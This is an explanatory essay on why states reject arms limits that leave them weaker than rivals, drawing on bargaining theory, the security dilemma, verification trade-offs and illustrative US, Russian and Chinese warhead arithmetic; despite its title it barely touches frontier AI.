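# Why states refuse arms limits that leave them weaker than their rivals, from nuclear weapons to frontier AI

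## What makes an arms limit unequal?

Rival states sometimes agree to limit their weapons, but they often refuse limits that would leave them behind, even when open competition costs both sides a great deal and makes war more likely. They are refusing asymmetric restraint, a limit that leaves one party with less capability, or with heavier duties, than a rival. Most of the thinking about asymmetric restraint dates from the nuclear age. Governments and writers now apply the same reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

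On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits on any arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has for years stayed out of such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Any numerical limit the three might discuss would start from that gap.

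### The basic terms

The economist Thomas Schelling and the defence analyst Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, complain that analysts cite this definition but forget how broad it is. In one well-known example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

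Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains from it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that China's government describes its nuclear force as the minimum it needs to stop other countries from using nuclear weapons against it or threatening to. Coercion uses threats to make another state give something up or change its conduct. (Schelling called this "compellence".) The UN Security Council coerced Iran by imposing sanctions and making their removal depend on Iran's return to compliance with its nuclear obligations. The same missile can back a deterrent threat or a coercive one, so a state may fear a rival's arsenal even when the rival calls it purely defensive.

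Verification is how parties check that others are keeping to a limit. From the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor some agreements by satellite, without sending inspectors. Inspectors can see more than satellites, which is part of the problem with using them. Egel and Vaynman point out that a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal what else is there, or make the base easier to attack later.

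Breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit. The Soviet Union went beyond the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, by developing a radar system at Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Breakout need not involve building anything so large. The United States keeps roughly 1,900 usable warheads in storage, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) explains that the country could put more warheads on its existing launchers. That would breach no treaty today, because New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Under a future treaty, these stored warheads would worry the other side.

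### How a limit can be unequal

The simplest way to make an arms limit unequal is to set different numbers for different states. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. A freeze has a similar effect without setting any numbers, because each state keeps what it has on the day the freeze begins. Any existing gap, whatever its cause, becomes part of the agreement.

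Other agreements give different classes of state different duties. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue eventual disarmament, while every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Daase and Kuhn, in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, call non-proliferation "always asymmetric" and say it fundamentally preserves the power of states with the weapons over those without. Even so, the treaty has 191 members. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was asymmetric in another way, because Iran accepted curbs on its nuclear programme while the other governments promised to lift sanctions. Centrifuges and sanctions cannot be measured in a common unit, so no ratio can show which side gave up more.

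A treaty can also treat its members alike and still leave one of them worse off because a rival stayed outside it. The INF Treaty placed the same limits on Washington and Moscow, but China never joined and remained free to build the missiles they had given up.

A state can also restrain itself unilaterally, without a treaty and sometimes without asking for anything in return. In 1990–1991 the American and Soviet presidents made deep cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons through coordinated declarations. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, notes that Britain and France then reduced theirs independently, though neither had taken part in the negotiations. Unilateral restraint is quick because it needs no ratification, but it is also easy to reverse. In 2021 the British government announced that it would raise its self-imposed limit from 225 warheads to 260.

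All of these involve consent, which separates them from denial. Members of the Australia Group, who coordinate their export controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons, restrict trade with countries that have not agreed to the restrictions. Counter-proliferation goes further and includes sabotage and military force. Daase and Kuhn cite Israel's air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and the American and Israeli cyber operation against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010, but they doubt that such measures have lasting effects on a weapons programme. A state cannot refuse an export ban as it can a treaty, though it can evade the ban, make the goods at home or retaliate.

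Agreed limits and denial are not always easy to tell apart. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and disarmed under it. In return, as Egel and Vaynman describe the bargain, it remained a sovereign country. Germany consented in a sense, but it had very little choice. The Iran deal also followed years of sanctions. It seems most useful to treat such cases as agreements that one side accepted under coercion, and to reserve "denial" for measures that don't need the target's signature.

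### The same rule for everyone

An arms limit can be unequal even when it sets the same rule for both sides. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 essay, divides the aims of arms agreements into disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage. A state seeking advantage can try to hold its rival to a stricter limit, or propose an identical limit on weapons in which the rival is stronger. The essay does not treat this as simple cynicism, because if some governments really are more prone to war than others, keeping them weaker may keep the peace. The rival, however, may disagree about which state is more dangerous.

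The same rule can affect states very differently depending on how many warheads they have. The figures below start from Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, which are more uncertain now that the end of New START has cut off official American and Russian data on deployed strategic forces. The ceiling of 1,000 and the cut of 500 are illustrations, not actual proposals.

| | China | United States | Russia |
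|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, January 2026 | 620 | 5,042 | 5,420 |
| of which usable | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| of which retired, awaiting dismantlement | none | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| A 10% cut removes | 62 | 504 | 542 |
| A cut of 500 each leaves | 120 | 4,542 | 4,920 |
| A common ceiling of 1,000 means | room for 380 more | 4,042 fewer | 4,420 fewer |

A freeze on total warheads would fix the ratios at roughly one Chinese warhead to eight American and nine Russian ones. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to about 620 warheads during 2025, and Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* cites a US Defense Department estimate that it could reach 1,000 by 2030. The American and Russian totals have been falling as the two countries dismantle old warheads. A freeze would therefore prevent China from building several hundred warheads that it may be planning, and would restrict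 the other two much less, at least for now, though SIPRI expects both to deploy more warheads in the years ahead.

A cut of 10% could increase the American and Russian advantage over China in usable warheads, even though it sounds more even-handed. It would keep the ratios of total warheads the same and narrow the gap between China and the United States from 4,422 warheads to 3,980. But the American and Russian totals include retired warheads that the two governments already plan to dismantle. Each could meet its whole 10% from those and keep every usable warhead, while China, which has almost no retired warheads, would have to give up 62 usable ones. The American advantage over China in usable warheads would then rise from about 6.0 to 1 to about 6.6 to 1, and the Russian advantage from about 7.1 to 1 to about 7.9 to 1. Applying the percentage to usable stockpiles would fix this, and China's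 negotiators would presumably insist on it.

Cutting the same number of weapons from each side is worse for the smaller party. If the United States and China each gave up 500 warheads, China would keep 120 and the United States would have about 38 times as many.

A common ceiling of 1,000 warheads would instead let China expand its arsenal by more than 60% while requiring the United States and Russia to dismantle over 4,000 each, about four-fifths of their stockpiles. An agreement that lets one party build more weapons can still count as arms control under Daase and Kuhn's account, which includes cases where one side arms, within limits, to restore a balance.

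Washington would also object to a ceiling of 1,000 warheads for each state. Brookings describes China and Russia as strategically aligned, and an American planner who adds their forces together would count 2,000 warheads against 1,000. In a commentary, Brookings argues that the United States cannot accept limits that let each of the two match it, and that Beijing and Moscow would not accept a combined total below the forces of the United States, Britain and France. If the two had to share a total of 1,000 equally, China would get 500, fewer than it has today. Brookings therefore concludes that equal ceilings for three states cannot be stable as long as one of them sees the other two as partners.

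Everything so far depends on counting warheads, but the choice of unit matters as much as the choice of rule. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has perhaps 34 warheads deployed with its forces, against 1,770 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia, so a freeze on *deployed* warheads would leave each rival with more than fifty times as many as China. They also estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either rival, so a freeze on those launchers would lock in a Chinese lead.

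The one offer on the public record has the same ambiguity. President Trump said on the morning of the Shenzhen meeting that China would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, but he did not say whether they would come from the total American inventory or only from the usable stockpile. A cut to the total inventory would leave 3,042 warheads, about five for each Chinese one, and retired weapons could supply two-thirds of it. If all 2,000 had to come from the usable stockpile, 1,700 usable warheads would remain, fewer than three for each Chinese one. Trump called deep reductions "a hard thing" to do.

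### Unfair or dangerous?

Arguments about unequal limits tend to combine two complaints, that the limit is unfair to the weaker party and that it endangers that party by exposing it to attack or coercion. The UN General Assembly's *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly* (1978) covers both in a single paragraph, which says that disarmament should be "equitable and balanced" and should leave every state with "undiminished security" at each stage. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the demand that China join disarmament talks "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible" in a briefing carried by CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk* (2025). Her reason, that China's forces are not on the level of those of the other two countries, could support either complaint.

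Fairness has no single measure, so each side can find a respectable principle that favours it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines justice in arms control as an equitable division of benefits and burdens, and fairness as treating like cases alike. That doesn't settle whether an arsenal of 620 and one of 5,420 are like cases. Druckman and Albin, in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, sort the terms of peace settlements by four principles: equality, proportionality, compensation and need. The common ceiling follows equality, and the 10% cut follows proportionality. A larger American cut in return for a Chinese halt looks something like compensation, and a state with two nuclear rivals could appeal to need.

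Whether a limit endangers a state depends mainly on what the state could still do with the weapons it kept and on who might threaten it. Britain has 225 usable warheads and France 290, but the difference endangers nobody because the two are allies. A freeze would hold China to an eighth of the American total, which is hard to call equal, but China would keep all the warheads it now relies on. Whether the freeze made China less safe would depend on factors that a warhead count leaves out, such as the accuracy of American missiles and the quality of American missile defences. The cut of 500 each applies the same number to everyone but could be far more dangerous to China than the freeze.

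Negotiators need to know why a government objects to a limit, because the remedies differ. A government that objects to unfairness may settle for compensation, as Iran did when it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. If a government expects the stronger state to attack or blackmail it, compensation is of little use, and the government will want to keep enough weapons to answer a threat.

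## Why would a state refuse a deal that saves both sides money and risk?

States buy weapons mostly for bargaining power, and they can spend a great deal on it without ever fighting. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. Two rivals who can roughly foresee where an arms race will leave them could sign a treaty that fixes the same balance today and save the money. Even the state that would come out of the race behind would benefit, because the treaty would leave it richer and no weaker than it was going to be anyway. So the inequality of a limit doesn't explain why a state refuses it.

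This puzzle comes from research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the destruction. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The weaker state has a 40% chance of winning. War is then worth 30 to the weaker state (40 minus 10) and 50 to the stronger one (60 minus 10). The weaker state should refuse any settlement that gives it less than 30, and the stronger should refuse to give up more than 50. Any split between those limits is better for both than war, and the range is 20 wide because a war would destroy 20 in total.

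Fearon's result requires the two sides to agree on the odds of each winning a war. If the weaker state believes it would win with probability 0.7, it will demand at least 60, the other will offer at most 50, and no deal will satisfy both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving that strength can put it at a disadvantage. Before its war with Russia in 1904, for example, Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

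Refusing a deal also carries risks. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If arming forever is expensive enough, a state may prefer to fight one war instead.

### The security dilemma

Two states that only want to keep what they have can still end up arming against each other. The standard explanation, from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Between the world wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, and he may well have meant it. But a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes could also raid another country's coast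 and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis compares disarmament to a hunt, an image he takes from Rousseau. All the hunters eat well if they work together to trap a stag, but one who stays at his post while another runs off after a rabbit gets nothing. A government that disarms while its rival does not is like the hunter who stayed, and fear of that outcome can defeat an agreement that both sides would have preferred to any other. Jervis found the pattern in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would be much worse off if Russia alone built a line, and if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. The memorandum therefore leaned towards building, and its author never mentioned that neither side might build.

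The strength of this fear depends on what a state would lose if the other side cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because, as an island, it had time to react once an aggressor had shown itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait that long. The fear also depends on the balance between attack and defence. Where defence is much stronger, Jervis notes, a state can be willing to have forces much smaller than its rival's. Accepting a lower limit than a rival's would then be fairly safe and require little trust.

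In Fearon's model, an advantage to striking first shrinks the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose striking first adds ten percentage points to the attacker's chances. In the example above, the weaker state would win with probability 0.5 if it attacked and 0.3 if it waited to be attacked, so it now needs at least 40 to stay at peace. The stronger state would win with probability 0.7 by striking first, so it will concede no more than 40. The range of acceptable deals shrinks from 20 to a single point. A treaty that left one state with fewer weapons but removed both sides' advantage in striking first could make that state safer.

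Fearon thinks the security dilemma is only part of an explanation. One state's weapons may frighten another, but that doesn't explain why the two can't find a bargain that calms the fear and leaves both better off than fighting would. Jervis himself suggests two remedies: inspections, and splitting one large exchange into many small ones so that neither side risks much at any step. A full explanation must include why states so often reject such remedies.

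### Does it matter who gains more?

A state may also refuse because it cares about relative gains, or how much it gets from a deal compared with its rival. The realist political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states judge a deal partly by the gap between the two sides' gains. In his formula, a state whose partner gains more subtracts *k* times the gap from its own gain. Suppose a treaty saves one state 8 and its rival 20, a gap of 12. If *k* is 0.5, the treaty is still worth 2 to the first state. If *k* is 1, it is worth minus 4, and the state should refuse even though signing would make it richer.

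Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry fades quickly once more than two states are involved, because a state that turns down a beneficial deal to hold back one partner may fall behind all the others. Robert Powell, in an article the same year, objected to treating the worry as a basic preference of states. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but if fighting would bring small enough losses, the gap matters because a partner that pulls ahead can use its gains to attack. The same states can ignore the gap and cooperate if war would be so destructive that nobody would start one.

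This exchange was part of a wider argument between realists and neoliberals, who put more faith in international institutions. In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis says the two camps disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states want security, rather than about how much conflict there is. The 1978 article had already taken a position close to Powell's on relative gains. It advised a state to let the other side gain from cooperation, but added in a footnote that those gains must not make the other side better able to threaten it later.

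Snidal's reply is weakest for arms limits. Often only two rivals matter, and they are dividing military power itself, so the side that gains more can use its advantage directly. Powell's condition offers more hope for nuclear rivals, because a nuclear war would do both of them so much harm. But it holds only while the weaker state keeps a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A state that might lose that ability has good reason to worry about its rival's gains.

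### Why a promise of compensation may not be believed

A state can have good reason to refuse an unequal limit even if it doesn't care about its rival's gains. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, a proposed treaty would cut the weaker state's forces by more than the stronger state's, lowering the weaker state's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.25. War would then be worth only 15 to the weaker state, and the stronger state would concede at most 35.

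| | Without the treaty | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker state's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Least it should accept | 30 | 15 |
| Most the stronger state should concede | 50 | 35 |
| Settlement at the midpoint | 40 | 25 |

If the two split the difference each time, the weaker state's share falls from 40 to 25. If the treaty also saves it 8 in arms spending, it is still 7 worse off, so it should refuse.

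The two ranges overlap between 30 and 35, so both states would accept a settlement of, say, 32 both before and after the treaty. The weaker state loses only if its rival uses its better odds to reopen the settlement. The stronger state could also compensate the weaker one. If it too saves 8, it comes out 23 ahead, and any payment between 7 and 23 would leave both states better off than without a treaty.

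Under such a deal, the weaker state would cut its forces and then depend on the stronger one to keep paying. If the payments stopped, the weaker state could either accept the loss or fight a war now worth only 15 to it. This is a commitment problem, because a state cannot bind itself in advance not to exploit greater power. Fearon used the idea to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. A state considering an unequal treaty can fear the same thing.

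Paying in advance would solve the problem if the sum were small enough. But if the prize yields 100 every year, the weaker state would be 7 short every year. If it values next year's income at 95% of this year's, the whole shortfall is worth 140 today, which is more than the 100 available this year. Powell argues more generally that a state can hand over only what there is to divide now, and that nobody will believe its promise to accept less in future than it could get by fighting.

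Powell's main result is that bargaining breaks down into war when power shifts by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In the example the shift is worth 15 a year and the surplus is 20, so patient states would not fight over it. But a state loses much less by refusing a treaty than by starting a war. To decide whether to refuse, the weaker state need only compare its loss of 15 with its saving of 8. This may partly explain why states refuse arms limits much more often than they start preventive wars.

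A limit on weapons is also a concession that weakens a state in the next round of bargaining. In a 1996 paper that Powell summarises, Fearon modelled such concessions as transfers of territory. He found that the two states never fight if each slice of territory changes the chance of victory only slightly, because the growing state takes only as much each time as the other will tolerate. War comes when one concession makes the chance of victory jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell then changed the model so that war destroys a fixed share of the prize, and found that a small jump is no longer enough. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the chance of victory would have to move by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

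By analogy, a state might accept a series of small cuts but refuse one that removed its last protected missiles. Even if the small cuts never lead to war, the state making the concessions ends up with less and less. A government that expects the whole series may therefore prefer to refuse the first cut.

Two states that trusted each other this far would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each would want the larger share. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that a government that looks eager for arms control invites the other side to demand concessions. American officials would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a treaty, while some Russian officials would rather withhold arms control as leverage in talks on Ukraine. Both governments may therefore hold off on negotiations that each would like to have.

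### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman think the fear of cheating explains less than it seems to about why states refuse arms treaties, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. Their theory is about why states so often won't allow inspections.

In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a settlement. The other state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. Without a deal, it refuses monitoring and arms, since new weapons would win it a better settlement. The monitoring state may then respond with force or more weapons of its own. In a deal, the other state promises not to arm and gets more generous settlements for as long as it isn't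 caught cheating.

The promise holds if cheating doesn't pay. Coe and Vaynman express this as an inequality, slightly simplified here:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds in any period with probability λ, and success is worth *G*. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. The cheater loses *S*, the surplus the deal creates, either when the new weapons appear or when monitors detect, with probability τ, an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The discount factor δ accounts for all of this happening one period later.

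In an invented example with no discounting, the surplus is 30, the cost of arming is 2 and its chance of success is 0.2. If the new weapons would be worth 60 to the cheater, monitors need to catch only one in six unfinished attempts, but if the weapons would be worth 120, they need to catch two in three. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a technically proficient state is easier to hold to a hundred nuclear weapons than to none, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the permitted number is zero.

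Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Sometimes satellites and spies are enough. When they aren't, the monitored state has to let inspectors in and risk exposing other secrets. The deal must therefore also meet a security requirement, which is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. Suppose deterring cheating means catching two attempts in three, which would take inspections at every missile base, but the inspected state is safe only if monitors see no more than they need to catch one in two. Then the two governments can't agree on a treaty because no level of inspection satisfies both.

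According to the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, even if cheating were very tempting and the other side could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, a state that breaks the treaty gets exactly what it would have got by arming without one, so the treaty adds no danger and saves both sides money while it lasts.

That conclusion depends on what the state gives up. Coe and Vaynman model a promise not to arm further. The state keeps its present strength, and the other side keeps making generous concessions because the state could start arming again. The weaker state in the worked bargain is in a worse position because it cuts forces it already has, and so loses some of its power to win concessions from the stronger state. Perfect inspections would not help it. A limit on future growth should therefore be easier to accept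 than a cut that changes today's balance, as long as the state can still resume its build-up in time.

The clearest evidence for the trade-off comes from Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting coup plots against him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive places such as the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

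The United States had some grounds for suspicion, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Other scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq was hiding nothing. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so its success is weak evidence of what a government still in power could have allowed.

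Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one without sending inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspections, which the Allies had already imposed on Germany with some success. The Admiralty opposed inspections in Britain because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level".

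The British case doesn't quite fit the theory. In the model, a state fears that the state monitoring it will exploit what it learns. British ministers worried at least as much that France, a friendly power, might discover how little it could rely on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on an arms freeze failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to improved spy satellites. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because satellites could not reliably track the small mobile missiles it covered. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. The later version gave inspectors access to a single production facility. A sensor there could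 detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Nobody knows how much of that spending better inspections would have prevented. Officials may also cite secrecy when they have other reasons to object. By the mid-1980s, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

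### When enemies do sign

Arms agreements are rare, but hostile states do sign some. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. This is a broad count that includes terms winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The book assumes that restraint can benefit both sides and examines when rivals sign a formal agreement.

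Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a state grows less sure what its rival wants, often because of political upheaval inside the rival. A government is most uncertain when it thinks there is about an even chance that its rival is a likely cheater. A government that was once confident of the rival's restraint may now hedge by putting an informal understanding into writing, with light reporting duties. One that was once sure the rival would cheat now sees some chance that it won't, and may risk a treaty with heavy monitoring.

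The book opens with the INF Treaty as an example of this kind of risk. In 1987 American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Advisers in Moscow had been studying President Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether Washington had become serious about restraint, but admits that precise accounts are scarce.

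The book and the earlier article can both be right about this treaty. Doubt about the other side's intentions gave each government a reason to seek a deal, and the redesigned inspections made one safe to sign. But the article suggests that a rival's intentions stop mattering once monitoring is good enough, while the book implies that monitoring is, in practice, costly and imperfect enough that governments still ask about them.

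### Is the quarrel the real obstacle?

The strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), thought most of this missed the point. Gray argued that states arm because they have a political quarrel, so a treaty on weapons treats only a symptom. They won't agree to limits that matter while the quarrel is serious, and they hardly need them once it eases. Gray joked, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", a line Keith Payne recalls in the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026).

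Gray's argument still has active defenders. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies it to Russia and China. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China are building up their forces to replace it and so have no reason to sign away the weapons they need. Dodge argues from history that rivals have not returned American restraint. The Soviet Union added strategic warheads after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and when the United States left that treaty in 2002, a new agreement to reduce offensive forces followed.

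This is fair evidence against the idea that a rival's build-up is always a fearful reaction to one's own. Jervis did not hold that view either, and blamed British leaders of the 1930s for treating Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. The 1972 example is weaker than it looks, because that year's agreements capped missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States was putting more warheads on its own missiles at the time.

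The strong form of Gray's claim is also hard to test. Enemies' failure to agree confirms it, but if they do agree, a defender can reply that relations must already have been improving or that the treaty was bad.

The best reply is that two states with a quarrel can still both want to pursue it more cheaply. Fearon's bargaining range exists even between states with directly opposed aims, and Coe and Vaynman argue that with enough monitoring it makes no difference whether either side wants to overturn the existing order. The treaties between the world wars are good evidence for their argument. The same governments, with the same quarrels, limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. They could watch each other's ships more easily than each other's planes, which can explain the different outcomes in a way that political hostility alone cannot.

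Gray's defenders can point out that the naval treaties collapsed in the 1930s after politics changed in Japan and Germany. They could also say that the danger of an inspection depends on the political quarrel between the states. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspections of his palaces because the United States was trying to overthrow his regime. If the United States had wanted only to get rid of the weapons, and Saddam had believed that, he could have allowed the same inspections much more easily.

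## How do deterrence doctrines make a lower ceiling look dangerous?

The government of a nuclear-armed state can fear a ceiling on its warheads much as Saddam Hussein feared inspections. The state's safety depends on being able to hit back after an attack, and a ceiling that seems high enough today may leave it unable to do so once a rival has better missiles or defences. This fear appears throughout the doctrines governments use to justify their nuclear weapons. The same doctrines also explain why some governments have been content with far fewer warheads than their rivals.

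### Deterring and compelling

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence by who has to act. A state that wants to deter announces what it will do if a rival crosses a line, and then waits. If the rival does nothing, its leaders never have to admit that the threat worked. A state that wants to compel has to set a deadline, or start hurting the rival and keep going until it gives way. To comply, the rival's leaders must back down in public. They also need to believe that backing down will end the matter, because a government that gives way once may soon face another demand.

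Schelling concluded that compelling a state is usually harder than deterring it, but a weak state's ability to resist compulsion depends largely on whether it can hit back. Suppose one government orders another to leave a disputed island and threatens a nuclear strike if it stays. If the second state could destroy several cities in return, carrying out the threat would be ruinous for the first, and the second state's leaders have good reason to doubt it. If they cannot retaliate, the first state would lose less by striking, so its threat is easier to believe. The stronger state may never need to strike, or even to threaten openly, since both governments can work out who would suffer more. A state without a second-strike capability therefore has to fear demands even from a rival that has no wish to attack it.

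Even if nobody could retaliate, a nuclear strike would have drawbacks for the attacker, such as fallout, horrified allies and a rush by other states to arm. Scholars dispute how often nuclear superiority has won concessions, but governments write their doctrines on the assumption that it might.

### Counting the warheads that would arrive

A rough measure of a second-strike capability is the number of warheads that would reach their targets after the other side had struck first:

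warheads arriving = warheads owned × share surviving a first strike × share getting past defences

A state with 300 warheads might face a rival that could destroy 90% of them in a first strike and intercept half of the rest. Thirty warheads would survive and 15 would reach their targets. If a treaty capped the state at 200 warheads, 20 would survive and 10 would reach their targets. If the rival later improved its defences to intercept 90% of the survivors, only two would. All these rates are invented, as are the others in the table.

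| | Warheads owned | Share surviving | Share getting past defences | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 300 | 10% | 50% | 15 |
| Cap of 200 | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| No cap, better defences | 300 | 10% | 10% | 3 |
| Cap of 200, better defences | 200 | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Cap of 200, missiles harder to destroy | 200 | 30% | 50% | 30 |

Ten warheads that reach their targets may deter about as well as 15. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, President Trump told Fox News, "You only need about ten", according to the Arms Control Association. That may be true of warheads that reach their targets, but at the rates in the top row, a state that owned ten would expect an average of only 0.5 to do so.

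Most of the fall from 15 arriving warheads to two comes from the better defences, which would leave the state with only three even if it had never signed the treaty. The cap does harm because it stops the state from building more warheads in response. To land 15 against the better defences, an unrestricted state could in principle expand its arsenal to 1,500 warheads, while a state held to 200 would have to raise the share that survives from 10% to 75%. The treaty limits the number of warheads, but the rival can still reduce both the share that survives and the share that gets through its defences.

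Averages also hide how the risk changes. If 20 warheads survive and the rival has a 50% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all of them is about one in a million. With a 90% chance of stopping each, it is about one in eight. A reckless government might take that gamble in a crisis. (The sum treats each interception as independent. If one type of decoy fooled every interceptor, the attacker would do far worse.)

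Real defences may also run out of interceptors. Suppose the rival has 15, and each stops one warhead. Without the cap, 15 of the 30 surviving warheads get through, but with it only five of 20 do. Cutting the arsenal by a third therefore cuts the retaliation by two-thirds. If the rival had 20 interceptors, none of the capped state's warheads would get through.

A lower ceiling can also make a state safer if it binds the attacker too. Suppose the smaller state keeps one warhead in each silo, and each incoming warhead has a 70% chance of destroying its target. An attack with two warheads per silo leaves 9% of the silos standing, close to the 10% assumed above, while an attack with one per silo leaves 30%. If a treaty held both sides to 200 warheads, the attacker could aim only one at each silo, so 60 of the smaller state's warheads would survive and 30 would reach their targets, twice as many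 as with no treaty. When a government complains that a treaty makes it vulnerable, it therefore helps to know how the treaty changes the other side's ability to strike first.

A state can tolerate being outnumbered if enough of its force is sure to survive. Forty warheads on a submarine that nobody can find would get 20 through the 50% defence, more than the 300 land-based warheads would. Britain has accepted fewer warheads to get more of them through. In the 1970s, under a programme called Chevaline, its engineers gave up one of the three warheads on each submarine missile to make room for decoys against the Soviet interceptors around Moscow.

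Secrecy can substitute for numbers in the same way. If data exchanges or inspections helped the rival find four-fifths of the missiles it would otherwise have missed, the state with 300 warheads could land only three instead of 15, the same loss as if it had scrapped 240 warheads. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, that monitoring must not reveal too much, is especially hard to meet when a state protects a small force by hiding it.

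### Doctrines for smaller powers

On 3 October 1957 Aneurin Bevan, the British Labour Party's spokesman on foreign affairs and long a hero of its left wing, told the party conference in Brighton that a resolution to give up the hydrogen bomb would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". Many of his own followers supported the resolution. Bevan wanted the bomb destroyed as much as they did, but argued that Britain could do more to bring that about if it had one to bargain with.

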